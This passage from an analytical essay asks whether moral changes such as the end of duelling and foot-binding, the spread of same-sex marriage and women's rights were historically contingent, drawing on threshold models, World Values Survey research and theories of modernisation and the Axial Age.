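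Crowds of 1,000 took only about ten steps, while crowds of ten stayed hard to predict. In a large society, if someone who would have acted deliberately is missing, somebody else will probably do the same thing by accident. A collapse is therefore more a matter of time and depends less on who happens to be present, at least where many people are already willing to change. Macy and Evtushenko found that outcomes could remain unpredictable where fewer people were willing, because they depended on a few accidental pioneers.

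People also hide what they think. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would reveal in a secret ballot, from the public preference they express to others. Someone who pretends to support a hated government avoids punishment but suffers from being dishonest. As the opposition seems to grow, pretending becomes less rewarding, so some people speak out. This makes the opposition look larger still and encourages others to follow.

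In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. Kuran thinks a revolution that nobody expected will look inevitable afterwards, because people talk openly about their old grievances once the government has fallen. His *Now out of Never* gives a similar explanation of the fall of communism in Eastern Europe.

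If many people are waiting for one another to move, the trigger could easily have come years earlier or later. A sudden moral change therefore suggests contingent timing, but its speed alone is not evidence about its direction. Both models take private preferences as given and apply equally well to tolerant and intolerant causes. The Iranian revolution was about as sudden as the revolutions of 1989, but it soon led to compulsory veiling. To judge whether a norm could have survived, we need to know whether it ended independently elsewhere, whether earlier attempts to end it failed, and whether it has come back.

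### Duelling in Britain

In March 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea, who had accused him of plotting against the Protestant constitution. Neither man was hurt. English law treated killing in a duel as murder and Christian writers had condemned the practice for centuries, but a gentleman who refused a challenge risked the contempt of his friends. Within a generation, issuing a challenge would have made a gentleman look ridiculous. The last fatal duel between two Englishmen in England took place in 1845.

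In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that duelling declined because people's ideas of honour changed. He thinks new moral arguments can't explain the decline, because the main arguments against duelling were old and well known. On his account, to have honour is to be entitled to respect under a code that one's peers share. Duelling had shown that a man belonged among gentlemen. As newspapers reached more readers, gentlemen who duelled risked being laughed at by people outside their circle. Men of lower rank also began to duel, so duelling no longer marked a man out as a gentleman. In 1838, for instance, a young linen draper named Charles Mirfin died in a duel on Wimbledon Common.

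Appiah's account fits the threshold model well. A gentleman who privately thought duelling absurd could not safely be the only one to refuse a challenge, but each man who refused without disgrace made refusing easier for others. What started the process is less clear.

Changes in the law are one possible explanation for the end of duelling, although bans alone had long failed to stop it. James I issued a proclamation against duels in 1614 and Oliver Cromwell's government passed an ordinance against them in 1654, but gentlemen went on duelling for nearly 200 years. Juries seldom convicted a man who had fought fairly. In 1841 the House of Lords acquitted Lord Cardigan of shooting an opponent because the prosecution had failed to prove the victim's full name.

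Army rules may have mattered more than criminal law, because many duellists were officers. In 1843 Lieutenant Alexander Munro killed his brother-in-law, Colonel David Fawcett, in a duel, and the government refused Fawcett's widow a pension. The following year it changed the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code, to state that an honourable man could apologise for an insult or accept an apology. Officers who duelled could lose their commissions. These changes made it safer for officers to refuse a duel, and officers had the most to fear from refusing. But the government acted after a public outcry, so the new rules may have ended a custom that was already in decline.

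Another explanation is the rise of the middle class. *The Code of Honour and its Critics*, a 1980 article by the historian Donna Andrew, argued that opponents of duelling offered a rival picture of society based on Christianity, commerce and equality before the law. As people who held these views gained influence, the aristocratic code lost its authority.

Andrew's and Appiah's explanations do not fit continental Europe well. Middle-class Germans took up duelling to show that they had entered good society. In France after 1870, journalists and politicians fought regularly, and the future prime minister Georges Clemenceau fought about a dozen duels. Duelling had spread well beyond the aristocracy, and the French press was large and mocking, but the custom survived in both countries until the First World War. A strong middle class and imitation by people of lower rank were therefore not enough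 to end it.

The British could therefore easily have kept duelling for another 70 years. Uruguay even legalised it in 1920 and did not ban it again until 1992. Yet duelling eventually died out in every country where it had been common, after quite different events. In the American South, for example, it faded after the Civil War. These countries had inherited the same European code of honour and knew about one another's reforms, so they are not independent cases. Still, the timing of duelling's end looks much more contingent than the end itself. The custom ended in so many ways, and has not returned as an accepted practice in any of these countries, so it probably had poor long-term prospects.

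### Foot-binding and the marriage market

Foot-binding began in China about a thousand years ago. A mother or other relative bent a young girl's smaller toes under the foot and wrapped the foot tightly, so that it grew into a pointed shape about four inches long. This was extremely painful for years and could cause infection, paralysis or death. By 1835, between 50 and 80 per cent of women had bound feet, depending on the area.

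The Manchu rulers, who did not bind their own daughters' feet, had already tried to abolish foot-binding in 1665 and again in 1847, but failed both times. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) argues that the custom persisted because it was a convention, a practice that each person has reason to follow as long as others do. Parents believed that a daughter with natural feet would not find a respectable husband, so even parents who hated foot-binding practised it.

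Mackie uses a diagram by the economist Thomas Schelling to show how families could escape. Suppose each family is choosing alongside 100 others. With invented numbers, let the value of binding be 0.5x and the value of natural feet be x − 20, where x is the number of other families that leave their daughters' feet natural. Natural feet become more valuable as more families accept brides who have them. Binding also becomes somewhat more valuable, because a girl with bound feet then has fewer rivals for the husbands who still want them. Now suppose a publicity campaign lowers the value of binding by 6 and raises the value of natural feet by 6:

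| Other families choosing natural feet | Binding, before campaign | Natural feet, before campaign | Binding, after campaign | Natural feet, after campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | −6 | −14 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 26 |
| 100 | 50 | 80 | 44 | 86 |

Before the campaign, a family that stops foot-binding alone loses 20. If 20 others stop too, the family does as well as when everyone binds, so a group of that size can form without its members losing anything. But families outside the group still do better by binding until 40 others have stopped. The campaign lowers this tipping point from 40 to 16, so the group of 20 is now large enough to make everyone else want to follow. The campaign alone would not have been enough, because a lone family would still have lost by stopping.

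Reformers in China used both methods. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. They took the idea from pledges to give up alcohol. Western women founded the Natural Foot Society in Shanghai in 1895, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The reformers also told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet and was laughing at China. Appiah stresses this last point, arguing that educated Chinese came to see foot-binding, once a source of family honour, as a stain on their nation's honour.

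Mackie cites figures from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, where the share with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must describe successive groups of girls, since most grown women could not have regained natural feet. He doubts that modernisation explains such a fast change, because other family customs changed later and more slowly. In a survey of urban China, parents had arranged 54 per cent of marriages between 1900 and 1938, and the figure did not fall to 1 per cent until around 1980.

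### Foot-binding and girls' work

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen, Hill Gates and Melissa Brown question whether foot-binding had much to do with marriage. In *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012), Brown, Bossen and colleagues studied 7,314 rural women and found that two-thirds had not married into better-off families and 22 per cent had married down. For most women, they found, bound feet made no significant difference to whether they married or married up.

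Bossen and Gates argue that mothers bound their daughters' feet to keep them sitting at work such as spinning thread, weaving cloth and making other goods that the family used or sold. When factories began to supply cheaper thread and cloth, this work lost its value, and mothers had less reason to keep their daughters still. In Harvard Gazette's *Unraveling a brutal custom* (2011), Bossen said that the odds of having bound feet were 4.5 to 1, or about 82 per cent, for a girl in Yunnan who did handwork for income. Without the percentage for girls who did other work, this figure doesn't show whether girls who did handwork were more likely to have bound feet.

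*Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) used interviews with 4,973 elderly women in ten counties of Sichuan and 2,710 in 20 counties of 11 other inland provinces. About 57 per cent of those born before 1943 had had their feet bound at some point. In the 11 provinces, girls who made handicrafts for sale, wages or exchange were 1.24 times as likely as other girls to have had bound feet, after allowing for birth year, county, family wealth and education. In Sichuan, they were 1.05 times as likely, after the same adjustments.

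These differences are too small to explain the end of the custom by themselves. If 62 per cent of girls who did commercial handwork had bound feet, a ratio of 1.24 would mean that 50 per cent of other girls did, so taking away the work would still leave half of the girls with bound feet. The larger effect is also less certain. When Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips resampled their data 10,000 times to test its reliability, the link with commercial work was no longer statistically significant in the 11 provinces, though it remained so in Sichuan. Girls with bound feet also spun no more thread per day than other girls, although one might expect them to have spun more if binding was a way to make them work.

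The surveys also raise problems for Mackie's model and for the view that government bans caused the decline. Women who had heard of a ban as girls were no less likely to have had their feet bound. Some women unbound their feet to avoid fines and bound them again when the inspectors had left, so their public behaviour differed from their private preferences. The custom also declined even though many women still believed that bound feet helped a girl to marry well. In Mackie's model, families stop binding when they expect to find husbands for daughters with natural feet.

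But nearly all the women came from rural, inland areas, where the reform societies were weakest, and most were born after 1905, when foot-binding was already in decline. By then the convention may have weakened enough that natural feet put a girl at little disadvantage. Coastal cities gave up the custom earlier, but no comparable survey exists for them. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips point out that factories were also spreading in those cities then, so the dates alone can't separate the effect of the campaign from that of industry.

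Both explanations could be partly right. In the example with 100 families, anything that makes binding less valuable lowers the tipping point, whether a pamphlet or cheap factory cloth. Even a modest economic change could have ended foot-binding if it pushed the marriage market past that point, in which case a small effect in a survey would understate how much the change mattered.

Only China had foot-binding on a large scale, so we can't check whether it would have ended independently in a second country. The closest comparison is with female genital cutting in Africa, which Mackie also explains as a convention. In a later chapter, Mackie reported that villages in Senegal had invented a public pledge of their own without knowing about his article. This suggests that reformers facing the same kind of convention can find the same solution, but genital cutting has survived in many countries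 despite decades of campaigns and economic change.

The failures of 1665 and 1847 show that opposition was not enough without some other change, and the reform societies of the 1890s depended heavily on contact with foreigners. Without these societies, foot-binding might have lasted decades longer, especially in the cities. It is much harder to imagine the custom surviving once Chinese women worked in factories, went to school and could see that women elsewhere lived without it. It has never revived, and by 2018 only a dwindling number of elderly women had bound feet. The campaign's date and methods look contingent, but foot-binding would probably have ended eventually as long as China industrialised.

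### Same-sex marriage

The Netherlands became the first country to let same-sex couples marry in 2001. Thailand and Liechtenstein brought the total to 38 in January 2025, counting Taiwan but not Nepal, where the law is still uncertain. The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1996 whether such marriages should be legally valid:

| Year | American support | Countries with same-sex marriage nationwide at year's end |
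|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | 0 |
| 2005 | 37% | 4 |
| 2010 | 44% | 10 |
| 2015 | 60% | 18 |
| 2020 | 67% | 28 |
| 2025 | 68% | 38 |

Public opinion can change because people change their minds or because younger people replace older ones (cohort replacement). The sociologist Dawn Baunach separated the two in *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006* (2011), using a long-running American survey. She attributed about two-thirds of the change in attitudes to people changing their minds and one-third to cohort replacement.

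People changing their minds must also have contributed to the rise in support in the following years. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 40 per cent in 2009 to 60 per cent in 2015. Even if every adult who died in those six years had opposed it and every new adult had supported it, support would have reached only about 50 per cent. In a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, 14 per cent of all Americans said they had once opposed same-sex marriage and now supported it. The reason they gave most often was knowing somebody who was gay.

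The threshold model may explain why this could happen so quickly. Many gay people had hidden their sexuality, and each person who came out made it a little safer for others to do the same and gave relatives and friends a personal reason to reconsider their views. Kuran's model also gives reason to suspect that people were just telling pollsters what now seemed respectable. Lax, Phillips and Stollwerk (2016) tested this in *Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?* They asked people how many statements on a list they agreed with, but not which ones. Only some of the lists included a statement about same-sex marriage, so comparing the average counts showed how many people supported it without revealing anyone's answer. They found no sign that people were exaggerating their support.

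Courts often accepted same-sex marriage before the public did. In 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that same-sex couples could marry, and voters in 13 other states responded in 2004 by writing bans into their constitutions. Campaigners first won a statewide vote for same-sex marriage in November 2012, in Maine, Maryland and Washington. In June 2015 the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide by five votes to four. One different vote would have kept bans in force in more than a dozen states, perhaps for many years, though most Americans already supported same-sex marriage.

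In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) followed 1,063 Americans before and after the ruling. Participants came to think that others had become more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. A court may therefore help a norm change quickly by changing what people expect of one another, even if it persuades nobody directly.

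Earlier attempts had failed. Jack Baker and Michael McConnell applied for a marriage licence in Minneapolis in 1970, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court dismissed their case in a single sentence. In Germany, a parliamentary committee voted in 1929 to decriminalise sex between men, but parliament never passed the reform, and the Nazis made the law much harsher in 1935. A country can thus come close to a liberal reform and then move sharply the other way within six years, which fits the description in *Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) of moral possibilities becoming nearer or more remote over time.

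Acceptance of some same-sex relationships has arisen independently many times. Among the Azande of central Africa, for instance, warriors could marry younger men and pay bridewealth to their families. But these marriages were temporary and unequal, and a warrior usually went on to marry women. Legal marriage between two adults of the same sex, on the same terms as other couples, seems to have begun only in 2001. Campaigners and judges in later countries knew about the earlier reforms, so the 38 countries with same-sex marriage are much closer to one independent case than to 38. Marriage was not an obvious goal either. Denmark had introduced registered partnerships in 1989, and some gay activists regarded marriage as an oppressive institution they should not join.

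No country had repealed nationwide same-sex marriage by the end of 2025, although the British territory of Bermuda gained it through a court ruling in 2017 and finally lost it in 2022, when its highest court of appeal upheld a ban. American support has slipped slightly from its peak of 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023, but among Republicans, who make up much of the electorate, it fell rapidly, from 55 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2025.

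Some governments have moved in the opposite direction. Russia changed its constitution in 2020 to define marriage as the union of a man and a woman, and in 2023 its Supreme Court banned what it called the international LGBT movement as extremist. The same year, Uganda introduced the death penalty for some homosexual acts. Burkina Faso, which had never had a law against homosexuality, made it a crime in 2025. Fewer than one in five people in the world live in a country with same-sex marriage. For duelling and foot-binding, the contingency seems to be mostly in when they ended. For same-sex marriage, it is too early to rule out lasting differences between countries, so the outcome itself may be contingent.

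## Whether economic development pushes values in one direction

Most countries that let same-sex couples marry are rich, and many that punish homosexuality are poor. Modernisation theorists think this is because values change predictably as countries develop. If they are right, many moral changes that look like the achievements of particular campaigners would have happened in any history that reached modern levels of wealth.

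The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed the best-known current version of the theory. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), they describe two shifts. In the first, workers move from farms to factories, and religion and traditional authority lose influence. Industrialisation made fascism and communism possible as well as mass democracy, so this shift does not necessarily make a society freer. In the second, most workers move into services and jobs that depend on knowledge. By then many people have grown up taking survival for granted, so they care more about choosing how to live. Education and office work accustom them to thinking for themselves. A welfare state also makes them less dependent on their families, so strict rules against divorce, abortion and homosexuality lose much of their practical purpose.

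People form their basic values when they are young, so on this theory values change decades after incomes do, as one generation replaces another. Around 1970, Inglehart found that among people over 65 in six West European countries, those who put economic and physical security first outnumbered those who put autonomy and self-expression first by 12 to 1. Among people born after the Second World War, the two groups were of similar size.

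Later surveys count against the idea that people become more conservative as they age. In rich countries, people born in the same years did not become more traditional as they got older. In poor countries whose economies had grown little for five decades, the young and the old held similar values, which would be surprising if aging itself made people more conservative.

### What the surveys measure

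Most of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples of the public in about 100 countries since 1981. Welzel uses twelve of its questions to measure what he calls emancipative values. Three are about equality between men and women, three about whether children should learn independence or obedience, three about free speech and public participation, and three about tolerance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Scores run from 0 (purely authoritarian) to 1 (purely emancipative).

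Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, used a similar measure called self-expression values, which also covers trust and satisfaction with life. They compared each country's average with other facts about it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relationship:

| Correlation of self-expression values with | All available societies | High-income societies only |
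|---|---|---|
| Income per person | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Share of workers in services | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Women's political and economic power | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Effective democracy | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for statistically. Income therefore accounts for about 66 per cent of the variation in values among all societies, but only 18 per cent among rich ones. This drop does not refute the theory, because correlations usually fall when the cases are more alike. But among rich countries, income is a weak predictor of how liberal people are.

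The correlations don't show what causes what, either. *Cultures and Persons* reports that Welzel examined 49 countries over time and found that greater wealth predicted a rise in emancipative values, and that more emancipative values also predicted a rise in wealth. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* describes a rival theory in which societies had to replace strong religious customs and hostility to outsiders with reason and humanism before they could develop. If that theory is right, development cannot make liberal values inevitable, because a society that never acquired them might never have developed. Any contingency in those values would also make modern technology more contingent, since it depended on them.

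Inglehart and Welzel also tested whether they could predict values. They built formulas from the first three rounds of the survey and used them to estimate the answers in the fourth, including answers from countries that earlier rounds had missed. Most estimates were roughly right and far better than random guesses, though that is a low standard. The formulas included each country's religious and political heritage as well as its level of development, so their success suggests that someone who already knows a country's history can predict its values, but not that wealth alone would be enough.

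That heritage has large effects. On Inglehart and Welzel's two main dimensions of values, Americans with and without a university education are less than half as far apart as university-educated Americans and university-educated Germans. The relative positions of countries have hardly changed since 1981. Inglehart and Welzel accept that the process is path dependent and that an economic collapse can reverse it, as happened in Germany and Japan during the Great Depression.

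### Why culture zones support both sides

In *Why the Future Is Democratic* (2021), Welzel sorted countries into culture zones according to their shared religious and political heritage. He found that these zones account for about 70 per cent of the variation in how democratic countries are, and that this share has stayed roughly constant since 1960.

Someone who thinks values are contingent can point out that the zones resulted from conquests, religious splits and empires that could have gone differently. If those events still account for most of the difference between democracies and autocracies, industrialisation has evidently not erased their effects. Welzel replies that the zones differ mainly in how far emancipative values have spread, and that in nearly every zone each generation holds these values more strongly than the last. He therefore expects democracy to keep spreading in the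 long run.

Both could be right, because the share of variation that culture accounts for measures differences between countries, not the direction in which they are all moving. Suppose Western countries average 70 out of 100 for democracy and other countries average 30. If every country gains ten points, the averages rise to 80 and 40, but culture still accounts for the same share of the variation.

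Welzel's evidence for the general rise is partly a reconstruction. For years before the surveys began, he estimates a country's values from the present answers of people who were alive then, assuming they have kept the values they formed when young. His account of democracy can be tested more directly. In the 1970s and 1980s several countries, including Chile, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and South Africa, had governments much more autocratic than expected from their people's values, and all of them later became democracies.

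Hungary also shows how flexible the theory is. Welzel says that Hungary's communist government fell because Hungarians were too liberal for it, and that its democracy later declined because the European Union had required more democracy than their values supported. These explanations are compatible, since people can want more democracy than communism allowed but less than the European Union required. But without precise measurements made beforehand, a theory that explains changes in both directions can fit almost any outcome.

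### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

The surveys cover about forty years, whereas the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris tries to explain how values changed over the last 20,000. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he argues that a society's values depend on its energy capture, the energy it obtains per person per day for food and all other uses. Foragers typically obtain less than 10,000 kilocalories, farmers between 10,000 and 30,000, and people in the richest industrial countries more than 200,000.

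Morris thinks "each age gets the thought it needs", because each way of getting energy rewards different values. Foragers move often and own little, so nobody can easily accumulate wealth or command others, and they dislike hierarchy. They also have no government to punish killers, and they accept violence in more situations than we do. Farming states need people to dig canals, pay taxes and work other people's land. Farmers therefore tend to accept kings, large differences in wealth and the authority of men over women, while their rulers suppress private violence. Fossil fuels support economies that need educated, mobile workers and large markets, and machines make physical strength less important. People in these economies reject political and sexual inequality and most violence, but tolerate moderate inequality of wealth. He thinks societies whose values suit their source of energy grow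 or conquer, and the others copy them or disappear.

Morris's evidence is strongest for farming societies, because hierarchical farming states arose in several parts of the world that had little or no contact with one another. Fossil-fuel society began only once, in Britain, and spread from there, so we can't tell whether its liberal values come from coal and oil or from the particular countries that used them first. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were also industrial societies, but they weren't liberal. Morris can argue that both lost out to more open rivals, though two cases are only weak evidence.

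The classicist Richard Seaford, one of four critics who replied in the book, objected to the slogan about each age and its thought. He pointed to ancient Athens, a farming society whose male citizens prized political equality. Morris treats trading cities like Athens as partial exceptions because they captured more energy than ordinary peasant societies. Athenians also kept many slaves and excluded women from politics, so Athens was less of an exception than it is reputed to be.

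The historian Jonathan Spence thought that categories as broad as Morris's leave out what life was actually like in the past. Acceptance of hierarchy, for example, covers both a Chinese empire that chose officials by examination and a European kingdom where nobles inherited power. This breadth matters for contingency because broad outcomes recur more easily than narrow ones.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people hold from the values they ought to hold. She doubted that people could keep valuing something they believed was only a useful adaptation to their economy. If she is right, people can criticise the values that their economy rewards, so energy may influence values without determining them. The novelist Margaret Atwood asked what would happen to our values if industrial civilisation collapsed. On Morris's theory, liberal values would last only as long as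 the energy supply, and the survivors would probably return to the values of farmers or foragers.

### The standing of women

If any moral change follows predictably from development, it is probably the rise in women's legal and economic standing. When fewer children die, women give birth to fewer and spend less of their lives pregnant or nursing. Service jobs don't depend on physical strength, so educating a daughter becomes a better investment. A country that keeps women out of skilled work is also at a serious disadvantage against rivals that don't. MacAskill's argument that competition spreads steam power therefore applies to this value too, but not to his example of vegetarianism.

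Women's legal rights have expanded widely. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections, and almost every country that holds elections now does so. The World Bank scores countries on whether the law treats women and men equally in matters such as work, marriage and property, and a score of 100 means full equality on the points it covers. *Women, Business and the Law 2023* gives a world average of 77.1, up from 45.8 in 1970.

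A country's wealth does not reliably predict when it made these changes. Turkey gave women the vote in national elections in 1934, when it was mostly rural and poor. Switzerland, already one of the richest countries in the world, did so only in 1971, after its male voters had rejected the reform by about two to one in 1959. Women's employment has not risen steadily with development either. The economic historian Claudia Goldin found that it tends to fall as a country moves from farms to factories, and to rise again once more women have secondary education and can get office jobs.

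Some countries have had only part of the change. In Iran, women make up about half of university students, but only around one in seven women is working or looking for a job. Several Gulf states are very rich and still give male guardians legal power over women's marriages. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008) that oil is partly responsible, because it makes a country rich without creating the factory jobs that have drawn women into paid work elsewhere. This supports Inglehart and Welzel's theory, which depends on how people live and work, not just on income. It also narrows the claim, because if history were rerun, countries could reach modern wealth by a route that does less for women.

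Some improvement in women's position therefore looks likely in almost any society with mass education, low child mortality and a large service economy. Equality in marriage, politics and pay is a much narrower outcome, and even the most liberal countries have not fully achieved it. Similarly, if MacAskill's hundred reruns had today's schooling and wealth as well as today's technology, the survey evidence would be a reason to expect slavery in fewer of them than he does.

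### Countries that have moved apart

In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) found that countries' values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022. We might expect the opposite if development were pushing every country towards the same values. They studied 40 questions that the World Values Survey had repeated over that period, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. The countries' average answers became more spread out on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent for whether children should learn obedience.

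The earliest comparison covered only 11 countries and the latest covered 52, so the spread could have grown just because the survey reached more varied places. Jackson and Medvedev checked this with 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries also differed more from one another in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the differences did not grow significantly in the 2010s.

On some questions, countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who thought obedience was an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent. Pakistan is still poor, so this is not a decisive test of the theory. Hong Kong and Canada make a better comparison, because income per person in both was about $25,000 in 2000 and doubled by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada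 and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

But both places moved in the same direction, and Hong Kong ended up close to where Canada had started. A growing gap can mean that one society is following the same path as another, but later. For example, acceptance of divorce might rise in one country from 10 per cent to 20, 50, 80 and 90 per cent at 20-year intervals, and do the same in a second country 20 years later. The gap between them would be 10 points at first, grow to 30, stay there for 20 years and then fall to 10. Jackson and Medvedev found that values diverged quickly at first and then more slowly, which would fit the middle of such a path. It would also fit differences that have become permanent, and distinguishing the two will require later surveys. These comparisons end before the eighth round of the World Values Survey, which was scheduled for 2024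 to 2026.

Jackson and Medvedev also report that richer countries in Europe have more distinctive values, but that wealth makes no clear difference in Asia or Africa. They suggest that wealth may have made Western countries more liberal without having the same effect elsewhere. Their measure is a poor test of this because it is a country's distance from the world median in either direction. An Asian country that started less liberal than the median would become less distinctive as it liberalised. Their simple averages are stronger evidence, since support for the emancipative values that diverged most has stayed roughly flat across Asia and Africa while rising on the other continents.

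Several rich societies have kept norms that modernisation theorists might expect them to lose. Japan still has the death penalty, and most of its public supports it. Singapore decriminalised sex between men only in 2022, when it also amended its constitution to protect the definition of marriage as between a man and a woman from court challenges. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that Saudi Arabia and Qatar may not have been rich for long enough to become secular, or that wealth may have led them to emphasise Islam as a mark of independence from the West. The first suggestion is reasonable, but unless modernisation theorists say how long the delay should be, no rich and religious country could count as evidence against their theory.

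Across all seven rounds of the survey, countries with similar incomes had similar values, and income predicted this similarity better than religion or geography did. But the effect of geographic proximity more than doubled over those rounds, so neighbouring countries seem to be converging in their values even as the world's regions diverge.

### Common causes, copying and power

When two countries adopt the same value, development may have led both to it, one may have copied the other, or a stronger country may have pressured a weaker one to adopt it. Only the first explanation would make the value likely to appear if history were rerun with different countries rich and powerful.

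Japanese women gained the vote in December 1945 under American occupation, and the constitution of 1947, which promised equality in marriage, began as an American draft. Japan had been industrialising for decades and had its own suffrage movement, so women would probably have won the vote anyway, but not necessarily then or on the same terms. Welzel notes that since the 1980s Western governments have paid to promote democracy abroad and made aid depend on elections. He thinks this led many countries to adopt democratic institutions that their people's values did not yet support.

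*The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, 1997) examines when 133 countries gave women the vote. Domestic conditions mattered less as the twentieth century went on, and international influences mattered more. Many of the later cases are therefore poor evidence that each country would have given women the vote without outside influence.

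Changes in law are easier to copy or impose than changes in private attitudes, because a government can sign a treaty without persuading its citizens. If young people in a country with little Western influence become more liberal as schools and cities grow, that is better evidence of a common cause than a new constitution would be. But few such countries are left, and people in nearly all of them can see Western films and websites.

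### What agreement would mean

Philosophers disagree about why societies would converge on liberal values, if they did. Michael Huemer thinks the simplest explanation is that people have gradually overcome their biases and seen that liberalism is correct. He defines liberalism as recognising that people are morally equal, respecting the dignity of individuals and opposing unjustified violence and coercion. He argues that attitudes to slavery, torture, war and the position of women have all become more liberal, and that this happened too fast for biological evolution to explain and in too many places to be a series of cultural accidents.

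Nathan Cofnas explains the same trend without appealing to moral truth. According to Arvan's summary in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (2021), Cofnas argues that most people in a hierarchy dislike being abused and press for better treatment out of self-interest. As societies become richer and less violent, people also find it easier to empathise with others, which makes them more liberal. On this account, the trend is not evidence that liberalism is true, because it would happen either way.

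Marcus Arvan agrees that Cofnas's argument defeats the claim that people are discovering moral facts that don't depend on anyone's wishes. But he points out that moral truths might be facts about what people have reason to do given their own aims. If liberal treatment is in everyone's long-term interest, people who pursue their interests would be discovering moral truths. This argument is weakest when applied to oppressors. Arvan argues that oppression eventually harms them too, because the oppressed revolt, but many slaveholders lived and died rich, and slavery lasted for thousands of years.

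Huemer's worry about coincidences has other answers. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, lists ways people come to agree without good arguments, such as fear of standing out, rewards for conforming and pressure from conquerors. For example, non-Muslims under early Islamic rule paid a special tax they could avoid by converting. Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, argue that belief in equal moral status spread because it helps large groups of strangers cooperate, though they note that support for it still varies widely around the world.

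For the question of contingency, what has driven the change matters more than whether liberalism is true. Huemer's and Cofnas's explanations both make a liberal trend likely in many possible histories, but they have different implications for the future. If people are discovering moral truths, they may eventually extend their concern to animals and to people not yet born. If the trend depends on victims who can resist, there is much less reason to expect this, because neither group can strike, vote or rebel.

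### New values and neglected ones

Survey evidence predicts how countries will follow others much better than it predicts where the most liberal countries will go next. Almost nobody predicted in 1945 that Europeans and Americans who grew up in the prosperous 1950s and 1960s would care about the environment and sexual freedom, though it makes sense in hindsight. The next major moral idea may be just as hard to foresee, and which country takes it up first may still depend on a few campaigners.

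Even a real broad trend can also leave out values with very large stakes. None of Welzel's twelve questions is about animals or future generations, so a country could get a perfect score while being indifferent to both. Development has had mixed effects on animals. Rich countries have passed most of the world's laws on animal welfare, but people generally eat more meat as they become richer. In China, meat consumption per person is more than ten times what it was in 1961, and much of the increase has come from factory farms.

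## Whether ethical religions arose independently

Ancient societies had much less contact with one another than the countries in modern surveys, so they are a better test of whether societies arrive at the same values independently. In *The Origin and Goal of History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Jaspers argued that five regions went through a similar moral change between about 800 and 200 BCE. He called this period the Axial Age because he thought the rest of history turned on it.

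His five regions were Israel, Iran, India, China and Greece. In Israel, the prophet Amos condemned people who sold the poor for a pair of sandals. In Iran, followers of Zarathustra taught that everyone must choose between truth and lies. In India, the Buddha and the Jain teacher Mahavira asked followers to master their desires and avoid killing living things. In China, Confucius told people not to do to others what they would not want for themselves, and his later follower Mencius held that a tyrant lost his claim to be king. In Greece, Plato had Socrates argue that it is better to suffer an injustice than to commit one.

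These teachers supposedly all taught that people should discipline themselves, that they have duties beyond their own family or nation, and that they can judge rulers by a standard the rulers did not set. If five societies reached these ideas independently, that would be convergence in values, just as the blowgun is convergence in technology. If the ideas had an even chance of appearing in each region, five independent regions would all have them only about 3 per cent of the time, so finding them in all five would suggest that the chance was much higher.

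But Jaspers picked his regions because they had produced famous thinkers. He was also writing just after the Second World War and hoped that a common origin would bring peoples together, which gave him a reason to stress the similarities. The differences were considerable. The Hebrew prophets constantly warned of divine punishment, but *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) reports little or no clear evidence that Confucians expected supernatural punishment for falling short of their standards. Jaspers's regions are therefore similar only when described broadly.

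### Affluence as a common cause

If the Axial Age happened, something should explain why such distant societies changed at about the same time. In *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions*, Baumard, Hyafil and colleagues (2015) proposed that these societies changed because they had become richer. They measured wealth using estimates of energy capture by Ian Morris, a member of the team. They concentrated on the valleys of the Yangtze and Yellow Rivers, the Ganges valley and the eastern Mediterranean between roughly 500 and 300 BCE, and wanted to explain movements such as Buddhism, Jainism, Daoism, Stoicism and the Judaism of the Second Temple period.

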